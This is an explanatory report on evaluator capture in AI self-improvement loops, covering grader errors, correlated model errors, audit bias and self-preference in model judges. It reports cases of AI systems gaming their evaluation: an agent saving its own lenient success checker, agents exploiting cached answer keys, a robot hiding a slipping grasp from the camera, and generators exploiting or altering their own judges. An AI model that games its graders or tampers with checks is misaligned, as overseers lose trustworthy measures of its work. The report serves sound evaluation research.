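# Evaluator capture in AI self-improvement loops: errors that candidate models share with their graders

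## The self-improvement loop, its grader and the meaning of evaluator capture

Developers increasingly improve AI systems in loops. Software proposes a change to a system, a grader scores the changed version, and the change stays if the score has gone up. The next round starts from the resulting version. No person has to judge each change, so a loop can run for hundreds of rounds, but which changes stay then depends entirely on the grader's scores. If the grader makes a consistent error, the loop can keep accumulating changes that score well only because of that error. In 2026, several researchers called this condition, or something close to it, evaluator capture.

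### One round of a loop

Most of these systems have the same five parts, under varying names. The proposer, now usually a language model, writes the change. The candidate is what gets scored, which may be a model, a prompt, a program or a single answer. The grader produces the score. The gate is the rule that turns scores into a decision to keep or reject, and the retained state is what carries over to the next round, such as a model's weights, its instructions or a library of code. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), a census of 114 studies of self-improving systems, divides a loop in nearly the same way but uses the terms improver, judge and promotion rule.

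Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a loop small enough to follow by hand. A language model reads a codebase and rates it from 1 to 5 on qualities such as readability and robustness. Reference ratings for the same codebases already exist, so the grader can be a short calculation: take the absolute difference between the model's rating and the reference rating in each case, and average the differences. The retained state is the prompt that instructs the rating model. (The rating model is the thing under improvement here, which is confusing only because its own job is to rate.)

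At the start, the average error is 0.96, roughly one point on the five-point scale. A second language model, the proposer, looks at the mismatches and writes a new version of the prompt. The rating model then rates every codebase again with the new prompt, and the harness (the code that runs the tests and collects the results) recomputes the error. The new prompt replaces the old one only if the error has dropped below 0.96. Otherwise, the proposer tries again.

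In one round of an early prototype, the proposer replaced the entire scoring rubric with a placeholder string. With nothing to rate against, the model returned prose that contained no ratings. The harness could not parse it and silently defaulted to a rating of 3 for everything. The error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the gate promoted the empty prompt. A constant rating can have a lower error than the model's actual ratings. Suppose the reference ratings for three codebases are 2, 3 and 4, and the model rates them 4, 5 and 4. Its average error is 1.33, while a constant 3 has an average error of 0.67 despite carrying no information about the code. Wahi points out that nothing in the sequence was a bug in the ordinary sense, since every component behaved as specified.

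Gates often use more than one criterion. In the research agent of *Infinity Machine* (2026), a change that added four lessons to the agent's playbook scored 0.944 against the incumbent's 0.927 on development tasks and tied with it on held-out tasks. The gate rejected the change because it cost 2.02 times as much to run, above the limit of 1.5. But adding criteria can't make a gate infallible. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) treats the gate as a procedure that must always halt with a verdict. It proves that if candidates can depend on that verdict, any such gate will sometimes accept a change that improves nothing or reject one that would have helped. The proof builds a candidate that is good if the gate rejects it and bad if the gate accepts it. This is a worst case, but much simpler candidates can also get through, as the empty prompt did.

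### The loops and graders of 2026

Loops that rewrite prompts change the least, since they alter only text. Training loops also change the model's weights. A self-rewarding language model, for example, scores its own answers and trains on those scores, so its judgments shape its weights. Other systems edit their own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites the agent program around its language model and keeps an archive of the versions that test well. The system in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) also searches over agents' code, but its evaluators change along with the agents, and a new evaluator takes over only after a check against an external anchor.

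*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) collects 1,250 papers on systems of these kinds, 74 per cent of them posted in 2026. In nearly all of these systems, an automatic signal scores the changes while a person audits the outcomes and controls deployment. Few published loops both run without any human review and rewrite their own grader, though outsiders can see only what the large laboratories publish about their work.

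The survey also ranks graders by reliability. Formal proof checkers come first and a model's unaided opinion of its own work comes last. Test suites, reward models (networks trained to predict a quality score) and language models prompted to act as judges fall in between. A model judge is a grader that is a language model or another learned scorer. According to the survey, demonstrated self-improvement follows this ranking, with strong results where answers can be checked, as in code and mathematics, and weak results elsewhere.

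A grader can reject right answers or accept wrong ones, so it takes two rates to describe its accuracy. The true-positive rate is the share of right answers that it accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Youden's index, J, is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of graders used in training language models, and the measured rates differ a good deal by type of grader. On MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, a rule-based answer checker rejected 10.4 per cent of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, giving a J of about 0.90. A language model doing the same job rejected 16.2 per cent of right answers and accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong ones, giving a J of about 0.50.

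What a loop keeps depends on these rates and on how good the candidates are. If the language-model grader checks 100 answers to hard problems, of which 10 are right, it will accept about 8 of the right ones and about 30 of the 90 wrong ones, so nearly four fifths of the accepted answers are wrong. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) reports a case of this in a simulated robot system called SEAR, where an agent wrote and saved its own checker for whether an attempt had succeeded. Of the 699 later attempts that the checker passed, 91 per cent had failed. That run finished with a success rate of 4.6 per cent, against 15.5 and 23.6 per cent for two sibling runs without such a checker.

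### Development score and audit

The development score is the score a loop uses to choose its changes. An audit is a measurement of the claimed improvement that the loop did not use to choose them. Chen, Zhu and Zheng give a simple model of how the two can disagree.

Let u(c) be the true quality of a candidate c, meaning its expected score on the tasks that the claim is about. The gate never sees u(c). It sees a development score

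r(c) = u(c) + b(c) + ε(c),

where b(c) is the grader's systematic bias towards that candidate and ε(c) is noise. Noise alone can produce apparent gains, because a gate that keeps the highest of many noisy scores keeps lucky ones. An audit on fresh tasks deals with the luck. It does not necessarily deal with b. Write the audit's own error as λb(c) plus some unrelated noise, so that λ measures how far the audit's grader has the same bias as the loop's grader. If the unrelated noise averages out to zero, the audited gain exceeds the true gain, on average, by exactly

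λ × [b(final system) − b(initial system)].

Suppose a grader overrates long answers. After many rounds, the loop has produced a system whose answers are longer but no better, and the grader overrates them by ten points more than before. An audit that uses the same grader in the same way has λ = 1 and shows a ten-point gain, even if its tasks are new. An audit using a grader with half the bias shows a five-point gain. An audit shows no change only if its grader's errors are unrelated to length.

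So an audit needs both independent tasks and an independent grader, and it can easily have one without the other. For example, a sealed benchmark might be scored by a model from the same family as the loop's judge. Chen, Zhu and Zheng add, however, that family does not determine λ, because unrelated judges can have the same bias and one model can show less of it under a different prompt. Many studies lack even independent tasks. Among the 90 studies in the census that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving, 60 per cent evaluated the result on tasks not used in selection. In a random sample coded by people rather than with an AI assistant, the figure was 45 per cent.

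### A term without a settled definition

Work from 2026 uses "evaluator capture" in at least two senses and also describes a closely related idea. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) uses the term for cases where a strong optimiser finds an imperfect grader's errors before it solves the task. The errors become a second target, which a more capable proposer reaches sooner.

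Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, define capture more narrowly and measurably. They study image generators that score their own pictures, and they call it self-verifier capture when a generator's score for its own images rises while an outside panel's score falls. They distinguish two ways this can happen. A generator can exploit blind spots in a frozen judge, or, if the two share trainable weights, training the generator can alter the judge as a side effect. In the experiment with a frozen judge, results on GenEval, a test of whether images match their prompts, fell by 7.6 points. With shared weights they fell by 9.4 points, and the judge got worse at telling good images from bad on a fixed set of pairs.

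Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, use "evaluator capture" for a different problem, the risk that an evaluator who earns money from the companies it evaluates stops informing everybody else. This risk is institutional, related to regulatory capture, and can arise without a self-improvement loop.

This report follows Wang closely in defining evaluator capture as the state in which a loop's decisions follow its grader's errors, so that scores rise without the quality they stand for. Unlike Chen and Pan's definition, this one does not require quality to fall, since a loop that runs for a hundred rounds without improving quality has also failed, and it does not require the grader to be part of the system it grades. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. Evaluator capture is one way this can happen, in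 which an automated search optimizes the score and the measure fails because of a specific error in a specific grader.

### What capture is not

Random grading errors are common and don't by themselves amount to evaluator capture. Gupta and Joshi count an error as random when its probability depends only on whether the answer is right. A proposer can't make such an error more likely, so the loop can't learn to exploit it. In one experiment in their survey, researchers flipped the grader's verdicts on 40 per cent of the training questions, and the language model Qwen2.5-7B still improved from about 5 to 72 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 76 per cent with clean verdicts. Noise can still do damage of a different kind from capture. A Llama model collapsed when the researchers flipped 30 per cent of the verdicts.

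A fixed bias in a one-off evaluation is not capture either. Someone who compares two finished models once, with a judge that overrates long answers, may pick the wrong winner, but neither model came out of a search against that judge. In the formula above, a bias that is the same for every candidate cancels out of every comparison, so problems arise only when candidates vary in how much they benefit from it. A loop produces candidates that vary in this way and then selects on that variation. In Wahi's phrase, the loop "does not average evaluator error away, it ascends it". *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) likewise states that the further a search goes, the more solutions it finds that score well without being good.

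Test contamination can make a candidate look more able than it is even when the grader judges every answer correctly, because the candidate has already seen the questions or answers in its training data or environment. In one of Wahi's loops, agents found cached answer keys and passed 100 per cent of their cases, when their real level was 68 per cent. The passing answers were all correct, so a better grader would have made no difference, and the remedy was to remove the keys.

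Tampering changes the process that produces the score. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* distinguishes a robot that moves the camera to hide a slipping grasp, which corrupts the grader's input, from an agent that edits the grasp checker's code. Capture can happen while the grader and its inputs remain unchanged. The distinction is less clear in loops that routinely revise their graders. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a system in which skills and evaluators evolved together. When researchers removed the fixed reference points for evaluation, one metric began to pass almost every case, while a separate score for the skills rose. Similarly, shared weights altered the judge in Chen and Pan's work. It seems reasonable to call both cases capture, because the loop's own ordinary updates did the damage.

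Finally, collusion would require a grader that knowingly passes bad work, or an agreement between grader and candidate. Capture can look the same from outside without either. In Wahi's later system, a language model reviews each proposed prompt change and returns its objections to the proposer, which keeps them in memory for up to three attempts. Wahi concedes that the proposer can converge on the reviewer's preferences instead of on the task. After enough rounds the two would agree on nearly everything, even though each had only done its assigned job.

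### The robot that parked on the sphere

Wang's robotics run is the longest record of a loop in this condition, and it tests the definition well because so much about it is innocent. The system was meant to improve a simulated household robot without any person writing robot code. The target task was to move mustard and mayonnaise from a kitchen counter to the top shelf of a fridge, in roughly fifteen steps. In each round, the robot tried the task, an evaluator with access to the simulator's internal state judged every step, and a GPT model analyzed the failures, including camera images, and wrote a code change. The change had to fix the recorded failure on replay and was then tested against the old code on new scenes and a held-out task. People could repair the harness but could not change the robot's skills.

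The run lasted 123 rounds. The gate accepted 57 of the 847 attempted proposals, and none of the 486 completed trials of the fridge task succeeded.

One of the step evaluators checked whether the robot had parked where its arm could reach the target. It treated anything within 0.85 metres of the base of the arm as reachable, but a robot arm's actual reach is not a sphere. The log contains 276 "reachable" successes at a distance between 0.849 and 0.850 metres. In these cases the robot had parked with the target just inside the edge of the sphere, and the grasps that followed could not reach it. The description of the robot given to the agents also omitted a lift in its torso, the only mechanism that would have brought the top shelf within range. The agents reported gaps in that description 34 times. Wang declines to call any of this reward hacking in the adversarial sense, because the agent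 did as it was told and "it was told wrong things".

The case meets the first half of the definition, because the step was scored as a success even though the arm could not work from the position reached. Whether the loop's decisions followed the error is less clear than Wang's account suggests. Wang writes that the agent's approach skill learned to park on the surface. But according to the round-by-round record, the reach evaluator was repaired after round 37 and the first approach skill was accepted in round 62, so the gate does not seem to have accepted a new parking skill because of the sphere. In nearly every round from 17 to 38, however, the loop sent its proposer to fix arm movements that did not reach their target, and the gate accepted none of those fixes. "Target out of workspace" first appears among the problems to work on in round 43, after the repair. This is what one would expect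 if the sphere had been passing bad parking positions, so that the resulting failures were attributed to the arm. On this reading, the error influenced the choice of problems more than the choice of solutions, and Wahi's empty prompt is the clearer example of a gate that keeps a change because of a grading error.

The sphere also cannot explain why the fridge task never worked, because the sphere was gone for the last 86 rounds. In the second half of the run, 57 per cent of the fridge trials failed at the first step, typically because the robot's vision software could find shelves but not tell which one was on top. Fewer than one in a hundred got through five steps. The gate also had faults, and it accepted 22 changes that had neither won nor lost a single comparison on fresh scenes. Wang acknowledges that this was a single run with no repetition and no control. The run shows how capture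 works inside a loop, but it cannot show how much harm capture did.

People ended the error. They made 113 repairs to the harness during the run, about two for every change the gate accepted. Most of the repairs concerned what the agents were told, what they remembered and what they were rewarded for.

The grader in this case was a few lines of geometry and the proposer was a language model, so they had no training data or habits of judgement in common. Capture therefore seems to need no shared error, only a mistake in the grader that the proposer's search can reach. The agents and the grader did share a wrong picture of the robot's body, which the harness supplied to both. I think this counts somewhat against that conclusion for the sphere, but not for the empty prompt. No belief about code quality, right or wrong, connected a deleted rubric to a parser that defaults to 3. The loop tried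 the deletion and kept it because the score improved.

A common origin is not enough either. Chen and Pan ran a control in which the same image generator scored its pictures by a different internal signal, its confidence in removing noise from them. This grader was as much a part of the generator as the other one, but optimising against it changed the GenEval result by at most 0.3 points.

A shared error does change how soon the trouble starts and which graders can detect it. According to Gupta and Joshi, a grader's false positive becomes exploitable when the system in training produces the trigger often enough for the reward to reinforce it. An error that the candidate already makes meets that condition in the first round, without any search. The sphere was eventually exposed because the next step of the task contradicted it when the robot was "in reach" but the gripper closed on nothing.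 Chen and Pan's captured generator produced no such contradiction. Its pictures stayed coherent, varied and typical of the original model, but got details wrong, such as a cat facing the viewer instead of the window, or a van in place of a white truck. The judge inside the model scored these pictures highly, and only scorers built by other people from other data detected the loss.

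## Errors that the candidate and the grader have in common

Two systems have correlated errors if one fails more often on the items the other gets wrong than it does overall. If one system is wrong on 20 per cent of items, another is wrong on 10 per cent, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 2 per cent. A joint failure rate well above that means something links the errors. In a self-improvement loop, the link matters most when it produces a shared blind spot, a class of errors that the candidate makes and the grader fails to notice. The gate can then let those errors through from the first round onward, even if the grader is very accurate on everything else.

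### What average accuracy leaves out

Suppose a candidate answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. The grader accepts every right answer and a random 10 per cent of the wrong ones, so it accepts 2 wrong answers. Now suppose instead that the grader shares half of the candidate's errors. It accepts all 10 of those and 1 of the other 10, for a total of 11 wrong answers.

Adding a second grader helps much less if it has the same blind spot as the first. If the graders' misses were random and unrelated, the second grader would reduce the 2 per cent to 0.2. With a shared blind spot, it also accepts the 10 errors there and reduces only the other misses, so the total falls from 11 per cent to 10.1.

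A grader's average accuracy does little to reveal this problem, partly because people usually measure it on other systems' answers. Suppose only one in a hundred wrong answers in a test set is of the blind-spot kind. This grader would miss that one and about ten of the other 99, a miss rate of about 11 per cent, compared with 55 per cent on the candidate's own errors.

Measuring accuracy on the candidate's own answers would show that the grader misses 55 per cent of the errors, but not which errors it misses. A grader that missed 55 per cent of the errors at random would also wrongly accept 11 per cent of all items and have the same 89 per cent accuracy. Adding a second grader of that kind, with unrelated misses, would lower the share of items wrongly accepted to about 6 per cent, compared with 10.1 per cent in the blind-spot case. The errors that a random grader accepted would also be scattered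 across classes, whereas 10 of the 11 in the blind-spot case belong to one class. A loop that trains on accepted answers would keep training on that class of error labelled as correct.

### Twenty-seven programs for one missile launcher

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

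*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. Individually the programs were very good, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply only about 126 inputs with more than one failure.

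The common faults appeared in programs from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results when numerical precision is limited. More than one checked only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which had already been debugged in an earlier experiment. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and that testing may remove the unusual faults and leave the common ones. The second possibility matters for self-improvement because a gate is also a test, and whatever passes it will contain many errors that the test cannot detect.

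Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. They counted 429 joint failures, against about 115 expected under independence, and traced many of them to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Joint failures were nearly four times the expected number for the agents and ten times for the students, although the two sets of programs are too different for a clean comparison. The students' failures overlapped heavily even though the students had no common training corpus in the sense that language models do. Despite the overlap, a majority vote among three of the agents' programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

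### Measuring the overlap between models

Researchers often use multiple-choice exams to measure how much language models' errors overlap, because the answers show both whether two models failed and whether they failed in the same way. The simplest measure is how often two models chose the same wrong option on the questions they both got wrong. It excludes correct answers because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. On a question with four options, two models that choose at random among the three wrong ones will agree a third of the time.

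This rate affects how many wrong answers pass when a grader checks an answer by solving the question itself and comparing. Such a grader accepts a wrong answer exactly when it has made the same mistake. If the candidate and grader are both wrong on 10 questions in 100 and choose the same option on 60 per cent of those 10, the grader will accept six wrong answers.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that uses all the questions and corrects for accuracy. They call it Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA, and define it as

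κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the observed agreement, meaning the average probability that the two models give the same answer if each draws its answer from its own probabilities over the options. The term c_exp is the agreement expected of two independent models with the same accuracies. If the models put average probabilities p₁ and p₂ on the right answer, and every question has k options, then

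c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (k − 1).

If two models each get 80 of 100 four-option questions right and are independent, they would be expected to both be right on 64 questions and choose the same wrong option on about 1.3, for an expected agreement of 65.3 per cent. If they are instead both right on 72 questions and choose the same wrong option on 9, they agree on 81 per cent, so CAPA is (0.81 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.45. A value of 0 means no more agreement than independence predicts, and 1 means complete agreement.

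### Developer, architecture and accuracy

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) applied the simpler measure to more than 350 models, mostly from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's and Stanford's Helm. It then used a regression to estimate how much of the agreement is associated with sharing a developer, sharing a base architecture, and higher accuracy.

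| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Agreement expected from random choice | 13% | 33% |
| Added by a common developer | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Added by a common base architecture | 7.6 points | no data |
| Added if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

On Helm, two very accurate models from different companies should agree on their errors more often than two average models from the same company. Some pairs agree on their errors for no known reason. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, chose the same option on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong.

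Kim and colleagues also used the strongest model from each developer as a judge, with the judge's own answers as the answer key. The judges overrated models weaker than themselves, because a wrong answer that matched the judge's own counted as right. They also underrated stronger models, which got no credit for right answers on questions that the judge got wrong. In a loop, this underrating could make a gate reject real improvements once the candidate is better than its grader.

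Goel and colleagues also found that error similarity rises with accuracy. They sorted 130 models into five accuracy bands and compared each model only with other developers' models in its band. CAPA, their similarity measure, was higher in the more accurate bands. They also had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 others without an answer key, and the judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own. The correlation between score and similarity was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after they controlled for the candidates' accuracy. This is related to self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own or related models' work, but it extends to models that merely make the same mistakes.

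The models in both studies are now old. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested much newer ones as judges choosing the better of two responses. On 400 pairs from the benchmark RewardBench, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. If two judges have the same error rate e and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that the second is wrong when the first is wrong is e + ρ(1 − e). With an error rate of 8 per cent and a correlation of 0.56, that chance is about 60 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for independent judges. This is close to the worked example, where half of the errors lay in the blind spot, but the overlap here is between two judges rather than between a judge and a candidate.

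Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. Among the six leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, the average error correlation was 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 among the three Gemini models. The correlation between these six models and small open-weight ones was only 0.07, but the small models were also wrong on about a third of the pairs. Hossain and colleagues had predicted that their open-weight judges would share more errors within a model family than across families. One dataset supported the prediction, and another gave a small result in the opposite direction.

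### Tempting options, hard questions and faulty keys

Models may agree on a wrong answer because it is tempting, not because of anything they have in common. Exam writers try to make wrong options plausible enough to attract anyone who doesn't know the answer. The chance baselines of Kim and Goel assume that errors spread evenly over the wrong options. Suppose instead that one wrong option attracts 70 per cent of all errors and the other two attract 15 per cent each. Two unrelated test-takers who are both wrong would then agree 53.5 per cent of the time, which would account for about three quarters of the gap between the one-third chance baseline and the 60 per cent on Helm.

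On some exams, models seem to share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time, which the study often attributes to an attractive wrong option. The answer key can also be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) compared 37 models on MMLU-Pro, an exam of more than 12,000 questions, and found seven questions on which at least 36 models chose the same "wrong" option. In six of the seven, the key was mistaken or more than one option was correct. Bradley considers such questions exceptional, and every pair of models agreed on errors more often than if they had chosen at random.

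Faulty answer keys particularly weaken the finding that better models have more correlated errors. As models improve, questions with faulty keys make up a growing share of their apparent errors. Two perfect models would appear to fail only on those questions, and they would give the same answer whenever the true one was among the options. The judges in Hossain's test made about 32 errors each on the 400 pairs, so a dozen wrong labels could account for more than a third of each judge's errors. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors hardly change the correlation, but they tested this on the weaker open-weight judges, which make many more errors of their own. The correlation among the leading models also stayed at about 0.47 after they adjusted for the difficulty of each pair. However, they measured difficulty by the open-weight judges' failures, which have almost no relation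 to the leading models' failures, so the adjustment could hardly have changed the result.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) uses Fermi questions, which ask for a rough estimate of a quantity and offer no answer options that could tempt models into the same error. The average errors of 15 models still correlated strongly from question to question, at 0.83 by the standard measure and 0.64 to 0.67 by measures less sensitive to extreme values. Removing questions with suspect answers made little difference. An exam writer's choice of options therefore cannot fully explain shared errors, though a common misconception or a hard question still could. Errors did not overlap detectably more among models of the same family than among other models.

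Forecasting gives a similar result but weaker evidence. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about events. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two forecasters who answered "50 per cent" to every question would therefore have perfectly correlated errors, even if they shared no beliefs about the events.

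Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, accounted for tempting wrong options when they measured shared failure among 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 models' answers to estimate how tempting the wrong options were on each question. Shared failure was still higher than this baseline predicted. However, the baseline assumes that two models fail on unrelated questions, so it also counts the effect of ordinary differences in question difficulty as excess. It can also understate the excess, because if common training had drawn all 38 models to the same wrong option, the baseline would attribute their agreement to the option itself.

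The differences between pairs are more informative, because every pair faced the same questions. Tieman and Markou measured how alike the models write by compressing together their replies to 100 unrelated open-ended prompts, which works better when the texts share more patterns. They also removed the effect of simple character frequencies. The excess in shared failure averaged 0.167 for the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086 for those that wrote least alike, out of a maximum of 1. The relation held on all ten benchmarks after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning, but it was modest, with an average rank correlation of −0.22 between difference in writing and shared failure.

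Tempting wrong answers cannot by themselves explain why some pairs of equally accurate models overlap more than others, or why developer and architecture have effects in Kim's regression. So models seem to share some errors because of how their developers made them. But the measured effect of a common developer or family is only a few points on one leaderboard and somewhat more on another, and it is inconsistent or undetectable elsewhere. A good part of the total overlap probably comes from the questions.

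In a self-improvement loop, the cause of a shared error affects the remedy more than the damage. Knight and Leveson remarked that, in operation, it does not matter why programs fail on the same input, and a wrong answer that passes the gate does the same harm whatever its cause. But replacing the grader with a model from another company will help only with errors that come from the original company's data or methods. If a question misleads every model, the loop needs a grader that evaluates answers in some other way, and if the answer key is wrong, somebody has to correct it.

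### What an audit inherits

The same overlap can also bias an audit. In the model from the previous section, an audit shares a fraction λ of the loop grader's bias b, so the audited gain is off by λ times the change in b. The census by Chen and colleagues also gives a lower bound on this error. The audit overstates the true gain by at least λδ times the expected number of accepted changes if λ is not negative, every accepted change raises b by at least δ, and no change lowers b. With λ = 0.5, δ = 0.2 points and 50 accepted changes, the overstatement is at least 5 points. So a bias too small to notice in a single comparison can produce a large false gain over a long run.

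It doesn't matter here why the two graders share a bias, because temptation and common training have the same effect on λ. If the audit's grader has the opposite bias, for example if it penalises the long answers that the loop's grader overrates, λ is negative and the audit understates the gain. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the model is a simplification. It puts both scores on one scale and treats the shared bias as a single quantity. In a real audit, the grader might share the loop grader's preference for long answers but not its preference for confident ones, and no single λ would then describe the shared bias for every candidate.

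The harder problem is finding λ. Suppose that both graders score the first and last versions of a system on fresh tasks, which removes the effect of lucky scores during selection. The loop's grader shows a gain of 12 points and the audit shows 9. The true gain could be 9, with the bias up by 3 and λ equal to 0. It could also be 6, with the bias up by 6 and λ equal to 0.5, or 0, with the bias up by 12 and λ equal to 0.75. All three fit the scores because the difference between the two gains equals (1 − λ) times the change in b, and more scoring by the same two graders cannot separate those factors.

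A third measurement can separate them if its errors are unrelated to b. Suppose this reference shows a gain of 6 points. The loop's grader then overstated the gain by 6 and the audit by 3, so λ is 3/6, or 0.5. But a reference that shared half of the bias would also show 6 points if nothing had improved. The calculation would again give 0.5, when the right value is 0.75. A reference with the same share of the bias as the audit would match the audit exactly, so the estimate of λ would be zero whatever its real value.

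Chen and colleagues propose references such as an executable check of the property in question, a panel of experts with measured agreement, or a fixed set of labelled cases. They mention a self-play study by Zhou in which the result depended on the choice of reference. The share of a model's answers that its own judge passed rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while accuracy on a hidden exact-match test stayed at 20 per cent. Judges from other model families and a strict panel of three judges also accepted many of the wrong answers, so an audit by those judges would have missed much of the failure that the exact-match test revealed.

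## Graders that favour their own or related models' work

A model judge can pass a wrong answer because it makes the same mistake or because it overrates the model that wrote it. Suppose a model falsely claims that a certain drug is safe in pregnancy, then grades its own answer. If it also gets the fact wrong as a grader, it will pass the same claim from any other model. This is a correlated error, like the agreement on wrong answers in the previous section. If it passes its own claim but would mark another model down for the same one, it shows self-preference. Self-preference can also occur when neither answer contains a mistake, for example when a judge ranks its own summary above an equally good one.

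To tell the two apart, a study has to change the author of an answer while keeping its quality the same. The early studies did not fully do this, and later ones have found a much smaller effect.

### When a model is right to prefer itself

Benchmark builders first noticed that models favour their own answers. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) studied the tendency in its own right. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised news articles, and each then compared its own summaries with those written by the other models and by people. Suppose GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's 70 per cent of the time, and GPT-3.5 prefers its own to GPT-4's 60 per cent of the time. The two figures total more than 100 per cent, so the judges disagree, each in its own favour. Every pair of models in the study disagreed in this way. This does not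 establish which judge is at fault, however, and a strong model that prefers its own answers may be right.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, checked this on mathematics, factual questions and programming, where the right answer is known. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. Models that were better at a task preferred their own answers more often, with correlations of about 0.8, but they were also better at picking the right answer. On mathematics problems that only one of the two models being compared had solved, Qwen2.5-72B was right 97 per cent of the time when it chose its own solution.

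However, when its own solution was wrong and the other was right, the same model still chose its own 86 per cent of the time. The two figures are compatible. Suppose a model compares its own answer with another on 100 questions, exactly one answer is right each time, and its own is right on 90. If it chooses its own answer on all 90 and on 9 of the other 10, then 91 per cent of its votes for itself are correct, even though it rejects only one of its ten wrong answers. The 86 per cent figure matters more in a self-improvement loop, because improvement has to come from the questions that the model still gets wrong.

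A model that fails to solve a problem will often misjudge answers to it too, whoever wrote them, so even 86 per cent does not establish self-preference. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and asked the judge again. They counted only the difference between the two verdicts as self-preference. They reran four earlier studies this way, including those of Panickssery and Chen, making 37,448 comparisons in total. On average, the judges' general weakness on these questions accounted for 89.6 per cent of the apparent self-preference.

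The remaining self-preference varied a good deal between models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 62 per cent chance of being the better ones, compared with about 43 per cent for other models' wrong answers, an excess of 19 points. For Llama-3.1-8B the excess was 0.3 points. On the news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured their own inferior summaries roughly 20 points less than other models' inferior ones.

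The substitute answers could be wrong in a different way from the judge's own, so some of the excess might still come from a judge repeating its own mistake. Roytburg and colleagues also ran a version in which both models had given the same wrong answer, and the results were consistent with the main ones but less precise. The Qwen figure rests on only 50 wrong answers. Some self-preference does seem to remain, mainly in larger models, but most of what earlier studies measured was correlated error or guesswork. A judge in a self-improvement loop still passes those wrong answers, and the main practical consequence is that hiding which model wrote them will not prevent this.

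### Holding the answer fixed and changing the judge

When open-ended work has no answer key, a study can test for self-preference by having different models judge the same answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight anonymised answers to each question. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven models did. The average difference was 1.22 places, ranging from 0.32 for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated consultations with patients, the average difference was about half as large.

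This method separates bias from ability better than counting wins does. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4 per cent of the competing ones, but the other judges also ranked those answers highly, at about second on average. The small Qwen model ranked its own answers above only 19 per cent of the competing ones, yet still placed them higher than the other judges did. However, an answer that others rank second can rise by only one place, so Opus's bias of 0.97 places was close to the largest it could have shown.

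The type of gate can also affect whether a judge's self-preference shows. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, yet ranked them 2.22 places higher, presumably because it marks everything strictly. It would therefore favour its own answers in a gate that picks the best of several candidates, even though it would appear to mark them harshly in a gate with a fixed pass mark.

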